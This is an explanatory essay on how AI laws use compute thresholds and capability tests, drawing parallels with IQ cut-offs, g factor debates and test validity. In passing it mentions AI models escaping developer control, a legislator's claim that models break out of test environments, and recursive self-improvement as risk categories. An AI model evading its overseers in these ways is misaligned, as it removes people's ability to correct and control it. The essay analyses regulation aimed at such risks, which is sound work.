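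The revenue condition makes sense as a measure of who can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger because an AI laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before it sells anything. The federal drafts of 2026 used other combinations. In June, the draft Great American AI Act, a broad federal framework, set the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million, ArcaMax reported. It also excluded companies with $50 million or less in revenue from the basic category of frontier developer, which the states had not done.

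The FRONTIER Act came out of that framework in July and put more weight on spending. A developer would enter the large tier with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI-related development spending, both over the preceding 36 months (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The "very large" tier would require revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI development and earned $60 million over three years would be large under this bill but not under California's law. If it had earned only $20 million, it would be large under neither. Spending is a better indicator than revenue, and the bill would arguably work better without the revenue condition.

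### Three routes into the EU's rules

The AI Act sets two levels of obligations for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

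Under Article 51, a model belongs to the higher level if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are supposed to establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Because such an evaluation could be slow and its result disputed, the article adds the rebuttable presumption at 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, which may be before training finishes.

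EU legislators gave a fuller reason for their threshold than the Americans did. The Act's preamble describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability, given the state of the art when the law took effect. When negotiators agreed on the figure in December 2023, the Commission explained that it would capture the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The EU threshold of 10²⁵ was thus initially set just below the leading models and the American threshold of 10²⁶ above them, a difference of purpose that explains the tenfold gap better than any disagreement about where danger starts.

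The construct is relative, like an IQ, because it depends on what the most advanced models can do, but legislators chose an absolute number as its proxy, in effect using a fixed raw score as the cut-off for a position in a ranking.

A model can also enter the higher level without reaching 10²⁵. The Commission may designate one, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

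- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
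- the number of registered end-users

The Act assigns no weights to these criteria, so the Commission has to judge each model individually. Designation can catch some models that the compute threshold misses. For example, a small model that performs unusually well in hacking tests could still come under the higher duties. But someone first has to notice the model, and providers of models below the threshold have no compute-based duty to notify the Commission.

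The 10²³ figure concerns the lower level. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission reasoned from a passage in the preamble about models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The standard formula shows how large that amount would be:

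10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens

A model with a billion parameters would therefore need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold and generates text, but the Commission would not consider it general-purpose because it performs a single task.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Few companies adapting a frontier model will use that much compute, so in practice most of the duties remain with the original developer.

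### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Compute thresholds determine which developers have duties. Capability evaluations mostly enter the law through the safety frameworks that these developers must publish. In a framework, a company states which capabilities it would consider dangerous and which safeguards it would then apply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring such frameworks, despite the political retreat from AI regulation.

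The trigger usually begins as a description in words. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model had "high" biological capability if it gave novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI then chose relevant tests, such as whether the model could solve laboratory problems that stump beginners. Staff considered the results alongside other evidence. If OpenAI decided that the model had reached the threshold, safeguards had to be in place before release.

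So a score alone rarely settled whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, because its evaluators could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. They had not concluded that it had. Arizona does the opposite in its hearings on intellectual disability, where defendants with scores above 65 must prove that they have the disability. Anthropic's approach also means that two companies with identical results could act differently, depending on how much doubt each accepts.

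Anthropic's policy at that time also used a compute count. A new model needed a full assessment if it had at least four times the *effective compute* of the last model assessed. Effective compute adjusts the raw number of operations for improvements in training methods. Anthropic used the count only to decide when to run the tests, and the test results then informed its decision about safeguards.

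These commitments were voluntary until SB 53 gave them legal force. A large frontier developer in California must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law sets no pass mark for any test. The company chooses the thresholds, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework.

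In effect, a number in a company document can become a legal threshold. This lets the tests change faster than a statute could. It also gives companies a reason to be vague, since a violation is easier to catch when a company has committed to act once a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks than when it has committed to weigh all the evidence. A developer may also revise its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. No US state would let a death-penalty defendant choose the IQ cut-off, but California in effect lets developers choose their own thresholds because the legislature had no tests of its own to put in the law.

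### The federal bills of late 2026

No federal statute imposes a comparable threshold, and neither does the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary. The White House is nevertheless pressing developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, a deadline set by its SI Force, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Three bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a statutory system for evaluating AI models, and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who would do the testing and what consequences the results would have.

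The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records as going to two House committees on 23 July. Its definition of a frontier model follows California's almost word for word, with the same phrase about integer or floating-point operations. (The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) prints the number as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations if anyone took it literally. The sponsors' summary has 10²⁶.)

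The bill would require very large developers to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body with a federal licence. To get its licence, the organisation would submit a plan setting out its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the regulator would have to find every part adequate. The organisation would then judge whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

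That standard requires much more from a test than a pass mark does. A score of 65% on hacking tasks is evidence about one capability, but the verifier would need to know the probability and size of a catastrophe and weigh them against benefits such as new medicines. No existing evaluation produces those figures, so verifiers would have to rely heavily on judgement. They would have some reason to be careful, because the regulator must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved fall short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

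A verifier that found an *imminent* catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model's development or use for 45 days after a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time after a full written finding. Under this bill, the compute count determines who is covered, revenue and spending determine who needs a verifier, and only an official finding about a particular model can halt its development or use.

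The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties of the same kind. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's November revision instead set a federal minimum and added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more powerful successors. Her former co-sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

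Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It too would rely on independent verifiers, but it would create a licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas FRONTIER lets them release a model unless the government intervenes. Testing errors would therefore hurt developers more under MONITOR, because a harmless model that wrongly tested as dangerous would stay off the market without any official having to issue an order against it.

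A separate group of senators has been negotiating a bill with a duty of care, which would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would cover models with the most advanced capabilities, though the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Such a description is closer to the construct than the 10²⁶ threshold is, but it would leave developers less certain about whether the law applied to them.

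The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Under the draft, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This would shift the choice of thresholds to the government from developers, who make it under SB 53. Hashim and colleagues regard the 18-month delay before most provisions would start as the draft's biggest problem.

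The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to specify and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. Limits on inputs could use familiar quantities such as training compute. A limit on the growth of capabilities would need a new kind of measurement, a scale on which a given increase means roughly the same thing from one model to the next. A pass mark on a hacking test wouldn't be enough, because it can show that a model has crossed a threshold but not how fast models in general are improving.

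## Reification: treating a score as the thing it stands for

The research group Epoch AI already publishes something like the scale that a legal limit on capability growth would need. Its Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as similar to an IQ test. The comparison is fair, so a dispute about IQ applies to the index too. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what a single number made from many tests refers to.

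*Reification* means treating a score or statistical summary as if it were the thing in the world that it summarises. It differs from using a bad proxy, which is a number that tracks its target poorly, because people can make this mistake in reasoning even when the number is a very good one.

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Shalizi reduced ten measurements of cars to two factors that together describe 83% of the variation among models. The main factor is roughly overall size, which goes up with price, engine size and weight, and down with fuel economy. Someone who knows a car's score on this factor can guess its weight fairly well, so the score works as a proxy. But no part of the car is its size factor, and an engineer who wants better fuel economy has to change the engine or the weight. To say that a car burns more petrol *because* its size factor is high would be to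 reify the factor.

People who reify a score tend to trust it over the evidence it was supposed to summarise. Goddard did this at Ellis Island when he trusted his scale even though the immigrants who had failed it seemed ordinary.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. The pattern extended, more weakly, to telling musical pitches apart. He proposed that every test score has two parts: a *general factor* (*g*) that all tests share and a *specific factor* unique to that test. In his theory, the specific factors are unrelated to each other, so *g* explains all the correlation between tests.

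The theory makes a precise prediction. A test's *loading* is its correlation with *g*. If two tests have nothing in common except *g*, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. Take four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation between the first and third is 0.54, and between the second and fourth 0.40. Pair them the other way and the figures are 0.45 and 0.48. The two products match:

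0.54 × 0.40 = 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.216

Spearman looked for such matches in real data, and his early results came close, but larger and more varied data sets did not. Psychologists responded to the poor match by keeping *g* and adding factors for narrower groups of tests, such as verbal or spatial ones. Shalizi considers the original theory about as thoroughly refuted as a statistical hypothesis can be.

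The general technique, *factor analysis*, starts from a table of correlations and looks for a few factors that would account for most of them. In a closely related method, *principal component analysis*, the arithmetic is simple when every pair of tests has the same correlation. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component describes this share of the total variance:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

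If six tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the leading factor accounts for (1 + 2.5) / 6, or about 58%, of their total variance. Shalizi points out that any set of positively correlated measurements will, as a matter of algebra, produce a leading factor on which all of them load positively. So *g* exists as a summary of test scores, and the dispute is about whether anything in the mind corresponds to it.

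### Thomson's dice

Spearman thought that the orderly pattern in his correlations could come only from a general factor. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, produced the same pattern with dice. If someone throws 20 dice, leaves ten on the table and rethrows the others, the two totals will correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions, because they share half their dice.

Thomson, a British psychologist, used 145 dice to stand for the causes of a boy's scores on ten tests. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and then applied Spearman's criterion, under which a value of about 1 indicated a general factor. The average was 1.04. Thomson calculated that a researcher would need more than a thousand subjects to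 begin to tell his arrangement from one with a real general factor.

A simpler version of the model makes it easier to see why this works. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent abilities, and each test draws at random on half of them. Any two tests will have about 250 abilities in common, so the expected correlation is:

250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5

The first component of six such tests accounts for about 58% of the variance, by the formula above. (A factor analysis that excludes the variance unique to each test would give 50%.) Yet only about 16 of the 1,000 abilities, or 1,000 / 2⁶, contribute to all six tests. A researcher who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor, even though no single ability produces it.

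Shalizi ran a larger version on a computer, with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 simulated people. In his first run, one factor described 48% of the variance, though only three abilities contributed to every test. Over a thousand reruns the average was 29%, close to the roughly one-third he gives as typical of real intelligence tests. He acknowledges that the simulated scores pass a statistical test for having just one common factor, which real test batteries fail. Drawing abilities at random from a pool is evidently too simple a model of real minds.

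Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, because he had shown only that the correlations could not settle whether it exists. He later promoted his model as the likelier account, and Tredoux criticises him for this in *A Gaggle of g's* (2025). In Thomson's mature theory, any ability in the pool can contribute to any test. Tredoux argues that such a pool is just general ability cut into small pieces, and he sees no reason to prefer reifying many little *g*s to reifying one. This is a good reply to anyone who takes Thomson's pool literally, but it doesn't justify Spearman's inference. A pool of a thousand independent abilities and a single mental power are different causes that would produce the same pattern in the scores. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary found in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although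 they imply very different things about how the brain works.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, discuss a third possibility, which Han van der Maas and colleagues had put forward in 2006. In their *mutualism* model, abilities start out unrelated and help each other to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily, for example, and a child who reads more learns more words. Suppose that each of two abilities settles at its own natural limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other, and that the two limits are independent and equally variable across children. The abilities will then correlate at:

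(2 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.55

This correlation is stronger than the one in Thomson's example, and here the two abilities have no common cause. The models predict different effects from an intervention. Under mutualism, teaching a child to read better should eventually improve other abilities, whereas under Spearman's theory it would improve reading and leave *g* unchanged. Such experiments could help decide between the models, but collecting more test scores on a single day could not.

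### Gould's argument and the replies

In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, made reification his central charge against intelligence testing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scores on mental tests correlate positively.
2. Factor analysis will find a strong first factor in any such set of correlations, whatever produced them. Gould's example was a ten-year record of his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies. All of them rose, so they have a strong common factor, which means nothing.
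3. The mathematics does not single out *g*. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone redrew the factors for the same kind of data and got several separate abilities with no *g* above them.
4. Factor analysis alone therefore gives no reason to believe that *g* is a thing in the head.
5. Those who ranked individuals and races by *g*, as an inborn quantity, had no basis for doing so.

John Carroll, a psychologist who re-analysed more than 460 sets of test data, gave the most effective reply to the third step. He pointed out that Thurstone's separate abilities correlate with each other. Factoring those correlations produces a general factor again, so Thurstone's method had only moved *g* up a level.

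Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of *g*, answered the fourth step by arguing that scientists often infer things they can't observe directly. He regarded *g* as a construct of this kind, which mattered because it was connected with things outside the tests, such as success at school and work. Tredoux cites a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence among adults, which at least shows that the scores reflect something besides a psychologist's choice of method. Like Carroll, he finds it hard to see what is supposed to be wrong with reification.

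Carroll and Jensen were right that *g* is a robust regularity, and a reader who took Gould to mean that it is an accident of method would be mistaken. But a summary's ability to predict outcomes doesn't make it a cause. Shalizi imagines adding physical fitness and good looks to IQ to make a combined score, and guesses that it would predict success in life even better. Nobody would conclude that it measured a single human quality. He makes a similar point about heredity. Height and the level of certain fats in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is heritable too, but it is still meaningless. Gould's fourth step therefore still holds, as does the part of the fifth that rested on factor analysis.

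An official who reifies a test score, believing that it measures a fixed quantity in a child, has little reason to try teaching her differently or to ask whether she understood the questions. Brigham made the same error when he compared nations on their total Army test scores, as he later admitted.

### "What the tests test"

In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *The New Republic* that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a narrow starting definition, to be used until further research justified a wider one, though critics often quote it as an admission that the concept is empty. Taken strictly, the definition guards against reification, because a low IQ then shows only that a person did badly on the test, and any further conclusion needs more evidence. The mistake is to define intelligence in Boring's way and then draw conclusions about intelligence in the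 ordinary sense.

Akbay thinks research on intelligence testing never got much beyond this starting point. He calls its history "degenerate bootstrapping", meaning that psychologists adjusted their definitions, tests and theories to fit one another, with too little from outside to correct them. He accepts that every young science begins with this kind of circularity. The earliest thermometers responded to air pressure as well as temperature, but physicists used them to improve the theory of heat, then used the theory to build better thermometers. Akbay says intelligence tests became more reliable and less biased over a century, but their content and format barely changed and they explained little about how people think.

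Test construction can reinforce this circular reasoning. If psychologists accept a new test only when it agrees with existing ones, the tests will agree more and more. Shalizi shows this with five imaginary tests whose correlations he generated at random. One factor described 56% of the variance. When he dropped the worst-fitting test, as a test designer might, the share rose to 68%, although the data had no underlying cause.

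The critical essay *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* argues that if designers had manufactured the correlations in this way, someone who tried to measure several independent abilities, ignoring *g*, should get many tests that correlate at zero or below. Thurstone tried something close to this, and his tests still correlated positively. Shalizi himself accepts that almost any set of mental tests will correlate positively. Selection has therefore probably exaggerated the size of *g* rather than created it.

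### A single number for AI models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind Epoch's index. Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, and each benchmark is useful only for a while, until the best models score close to 100%. The researchers therefore borrowed a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

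score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores together. In the paper, these were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

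The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who looked only at ARC-AGI would think the model had improved far more than its WeirdML scores suggest.

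#### Where the intervals come from

The index puts both benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. That equality comes from the assumed curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-curve converts scores into capability like this:

| Improvement in score | Gain in capability |
|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 unit |
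| 73% to 88% | 1 unit |
| 88% to 95% | 1 unit |

With the S-curve, the last seven percentage points count for as much as the first 23. That may be right, since the last tasks to be solved are usually the hardest. But with a straight line, the first improvement would be more than three times as large as the last. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, and it accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. The data therefore provide almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

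The choice of curve should have little effect on ranking, because both curves rise with capability and look much alike in the middle. The index is therefore much better evidence of which model is more capable than of how much more capable it is. IQ has the same limitation, since the test results don't show that going from 70 to 85 adds as much intelligence as going from 130 to 145.

For most research this is a minor nuisance. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) criticizes the practice of plotting benchmark scores over time and then doing arithmetic on them to look for speed-ups. But if a regulator limited the improvement in a developer's models to 15 index points a year, whether the developer had broken the limit could depend on which of two equally good curves the regulator had picked.

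#### Is there a *g* for language models?

Several researchers have looked for a general factor in benchmark results. David Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed a public leaderboard of 1,232 models and another of 88, and reported that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance, far more than *g* explains in people. But the larger leaderboard then used only a handful of benchmarks, and many of its entries were modified versions of the same few models, so they provided much less evidence than 1,232 unrelated people would. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

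The data behind Epoch's index are similarly mixed. One number per model predicts most scores well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis of essentially the same data, in which two components explain most of the variance. The first is close to the index. The analyst named the second "Claudiness", after Anthropic's models, because it combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics.

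Gould's turtle example is more relevant to AI benchmarks than it was to human tests. Psychologists usually compare people of the same age who take a test at about the same time. The models in these data sets came out over several years, during which developers improved nearly everything at once. Almost any two benchmarks would therefore correlate, just as the turtle's weight correlated with the price of cheese as both rose over time. A fairer search for an AI *g* would compare models of similar size released at the same time.

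Unlike Spearman, however, AI researchers have a plausible common cause that they can measure and change, which is training compute. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Developers can train a family of models that differ mainly in scale and see many skills improve together. This gives the AI factor a better causal explanation than *g* has ever had, but training acts on the whole model, so the shared improvement doesn't show that the model contains one general ability.

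Ho and colleagues do not reify their index. They write that capability obviously cannot be captured by one number, and that they assumed it could for simplicity. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. If someone split one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, the method would give it roughly double the weight, even though no model had changed. Placing humans on the same scale as models makes the index even harder to interpret. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a proposed extension with separate axes for different skills, notes that some tasks are trivial for humans and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both.

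Like *g*, the index is useful despite all this. It closely tracks a separate measure, the length of the software tasks a model can complete, and accounts for 85% of the variation in that measure's logarithm. A legislator could use it to get a rough idea of which models are near the frontier. But Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A model built only for hacking might therefore get an unremarkable score, and an official who treated the index as capability itself would see no reason to test it.

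### When the law supplies the definition

In 1950 Thomson allowed that a statistical factor might become real in the sense of being "useful and influential in the lives of men" (quoted in Tredoux). Law can make any number real in this sense. Companies on either side of the 10²⁶-operation threshold have different obligations, whether or not it marks a natural boundary among AI models.

Laws differ in how closely they tie the number to the construct. California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to produce the most capable model in the world, nobody could argue in a California court that it was a frontier model, because the statute gives the term no other meaning. The statute defines the category by its proxy, as Boring defined intelligence by what the tests test.

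The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model's capabilities from the number of operations used to train it, because the operation count only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities. The count can therefore give the wrong result for a particular model, and the provider or the Commission has a way to correct it.

California's legislators stipulated their definition of a frontier model, so it can't be false, and they accepted that it might leave out dangerous models. It becomes a reification only when someone reasons from the label, for instance by concluding that a model is safe because it is not a frontier model. Governor Newsom had a similar worry when he vetoed the earlier bill. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk separately, so it does not treat size as danger. But only developers above the compute threshold have to assess that risk, so the better definition is not applied to the dangerous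 models that the threshold misses.

Arizona's death-penalty statute falls in between. Its IQ cut-off is part of a definition, but courts must allow for the test's margin of error. That margin covers the gap between a defendant's score and the average he would get over many testings, but not the gap between that average and his actual intellectual functioning. A defendant who scores 72 can argue that his true score may be 69. But the wording of the definition doesn't let him argue that 72 is accurate and that he still functions as badly as someone at 69. His difficulties in everyday life don't make up for a score that is too high, either.

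A presumption can also become a definition if nobody can rebut it. To show that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations lacks high-impact capabilities, a provider needs an accepted way of measuring them. Without one, the provider could dispute only the operation count, and the EU's rule would work in practice much as California's does.

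## Validity: whether the measure tracks what the law cares about

A provider that wants to rebut the EU's presumption has to offer other evidence about its model, such as benchmark scores, and the Commission must decide whether that evidence supports the provider's conclusion. Psychologists would call this a question of *validity*, the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. A test can't be valid in general, because the same score may justify one decision and not another. For example, a bathroom scale can show whether a suitcase is under an airline's weight limit, but even an accurate reading of the owner's weight is poor evidence of whether the owner is healthy.

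### From tests to uses

Early testers usually validated a test by correlating it with a *criterion*, an outcome that everyone accepted as a true measure of the trait or skill. For example, an employer can compare scores on a typing test with typing speed at work. In 1955 the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a method for constructs that have no such criterion, such as anxiety or intelligence. Researchers would set out a theory of the construct, including what should raise it and which other measures should correlate with it, and then test the theory's predictions. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory is wrong, and researchers need more evidence to find out which.

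*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this approach to AI. If benchmarks such as MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should agree to some degree (*convergent validity*). Those scores should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). Discriminant validity is hard to show for AI models because nearly all benchmarks correlate. If scores on a hacking test correlate as strongly with scores on a history exam as with scores on another hacking test, the test mostly measures general ability, which is not enough to support a rule about cyberattacks.

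Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, argued in 1989 that validity also covers the actions people take based on test scores. He thought harmful consequences counted against a test's validity if they arose because the test missed part of what it was meant to measure or measured something irrelevant. Goddard's scale at Ellis Island also measured schooling and knowledge of American life, so Messick would have treated the resulting misdiagnoses as evidence against its validity for that use.

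Some theorists think this stretches the word "validity" too far. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in scores, and that whether to use the test is a separate question. Their condition is simpler than Messick's but hard to meet. Spearman's general factor and Thomson's pool of abilities fit the same scores equally well, so nobody can yet show that a single property causes differences in IQ. Legislators still need an answer to Messick's broader question, because they are choosing an action.

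### The chain from score to decision

Michael Kane, another American measurement theorist, turned these ideas into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score should write out every inference between the raw performance and the decision, and then look for evidence for each one. Here is his chain for a defendant in Arizona and for a model in the EU:

| Inference | Arizona's IQ cut-off of 70 | The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations |
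|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The examiner marked the answers correctly and the norms suit this defendant, so his IQ is 68 | The developer counted the right operations, so training took 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Generalisation | He would average about 68 over many testings | Another engineer who applied the same rules would get about the same total |
| Extrapolation | Someone who averages 68 has very limited intellectual functioning outside the test room too | A model trained with that much computation can match or exceed the most advanced models |
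| Decision | If his everyday functioning is also impaired and the disability began in childhood, he is not culpable enough for a death sentence | Such a model could cause widespread harm, so its developer should test it and reduce the risks |

The argument fails if any one inference fails. Compute does well on scoring and generalisation but is weak on extrapolation. An IQ test requires less extrapolation, since examinees have to reason, but its scoring can go badly wrong if the norms come from people unlike the examinee. The decision inference always includes a value judgement, such as how much intellectual disability should reduce a punishment, which no correlation can establish.

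### What intelligence tests predict

Some of the best evidence that intelligence tests predict performance beyond the test itself comes from schools. In a 2007 study, Ian Deary and colleagues compared the test results of more than 70,000 English children at age 11 with their national exam results at 16. The general factor in the tests correlated at 0.81 with the general factor in the exam grades. That is a very strong correlation over five years, although the tests and exams are similar in that both involve answering written questions.

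Job performance is harder to predict, and the estimate of how well intelligence tests predict it has fallen. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research in 1998 and put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Psychologists cited this figure for decades. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined the calculations and estimated the correlation at 0.31, below their estimate of 0.42 for structured interviews.

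The tests had not become worse. The two teams disagreed about a statistical correction for *range restriction*. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, the employees' scores will be bunched together, and the correlation with performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. The standard correction uses *r*, the correlation among employees, and *U*, the ratio of the applicants' spread of scores to the employees'. With *r* = 0.30 and *U* = 1.5:

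corrected correlation = (U × r) / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1)) = 0.45 / √1.1125 ≈ 0.43

This is reasonable when the employer used the test to hire. But in many of the studies, researchers tested employees who had been hired in some other way, so their scores probably varied almost as widely as the applicants'. Sackett and colleagues argued that Schmidt and Hunter inflated the average by applying a large correction to these studies too. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that employers who hire on education or interviews still screen indirectly for ability, so making no correction gives too low a figure. The true value may lie between the two estimates, but Sackett's group has the stronger argument against applying one large correction to every study.

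The difference matters to an employer. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.51 means that about 67% of people in the top half on the test will also be in the top half at work. At 0.31 the share is 60%, and a useless test would give 50%. An employer hiring thousands of people can still gain a lot from a test with a correlation of 0.31, and the legal question in US employment law is whether a test is related to the job. None of this evidence supports Arizona's cut-off, since the state isn't trying to predict how well a defendant would do at work. Evidence for the cut-off would have to show that people who score below 70 reason and understand in ways that bear on their culpability.

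### Training compute as a first filter

Epoch AI wrote in a joint essay with writers from Google DeepMind that when legislators drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training (*pretraining*) made up 90–99% of all training compute, and more of it fairly reliably produced a more capable model. The essay describes several techniques that have since weakened the connection between pretraining compute and capability.

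Reinforcement learning is the most important. OpenAI probably built o1 by giving GPT-4o additional training in step-by-step reasoning, using less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. The two models would have nearly the same operation count. Epoch AI believes the same extra compute would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had used it for more pretraining.

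In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. Rules usually count only the student's own training. So if a company used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a teacher and 3 × 10²⁵ to train a student, the student would fall below the American threshold even though most of what it learned came from a model above the threshold.

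Computation used to run a trained model doesn't count either. A customer can get much better results from the same model, without adding to the developer's total, by letting it use more computation on each answer or by giving it a web browser and a place to run code.

Epoch AI still sees good reasons to keep compute as a first filter. Compute can be predicted before training starts, audited afterwards, and measured in the same unit for every company. Epoch AI also assumes that the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing in the models with the most compute. If so, a threshold can pick out the models that deserve scrutiny without predicting exactly what each can do.

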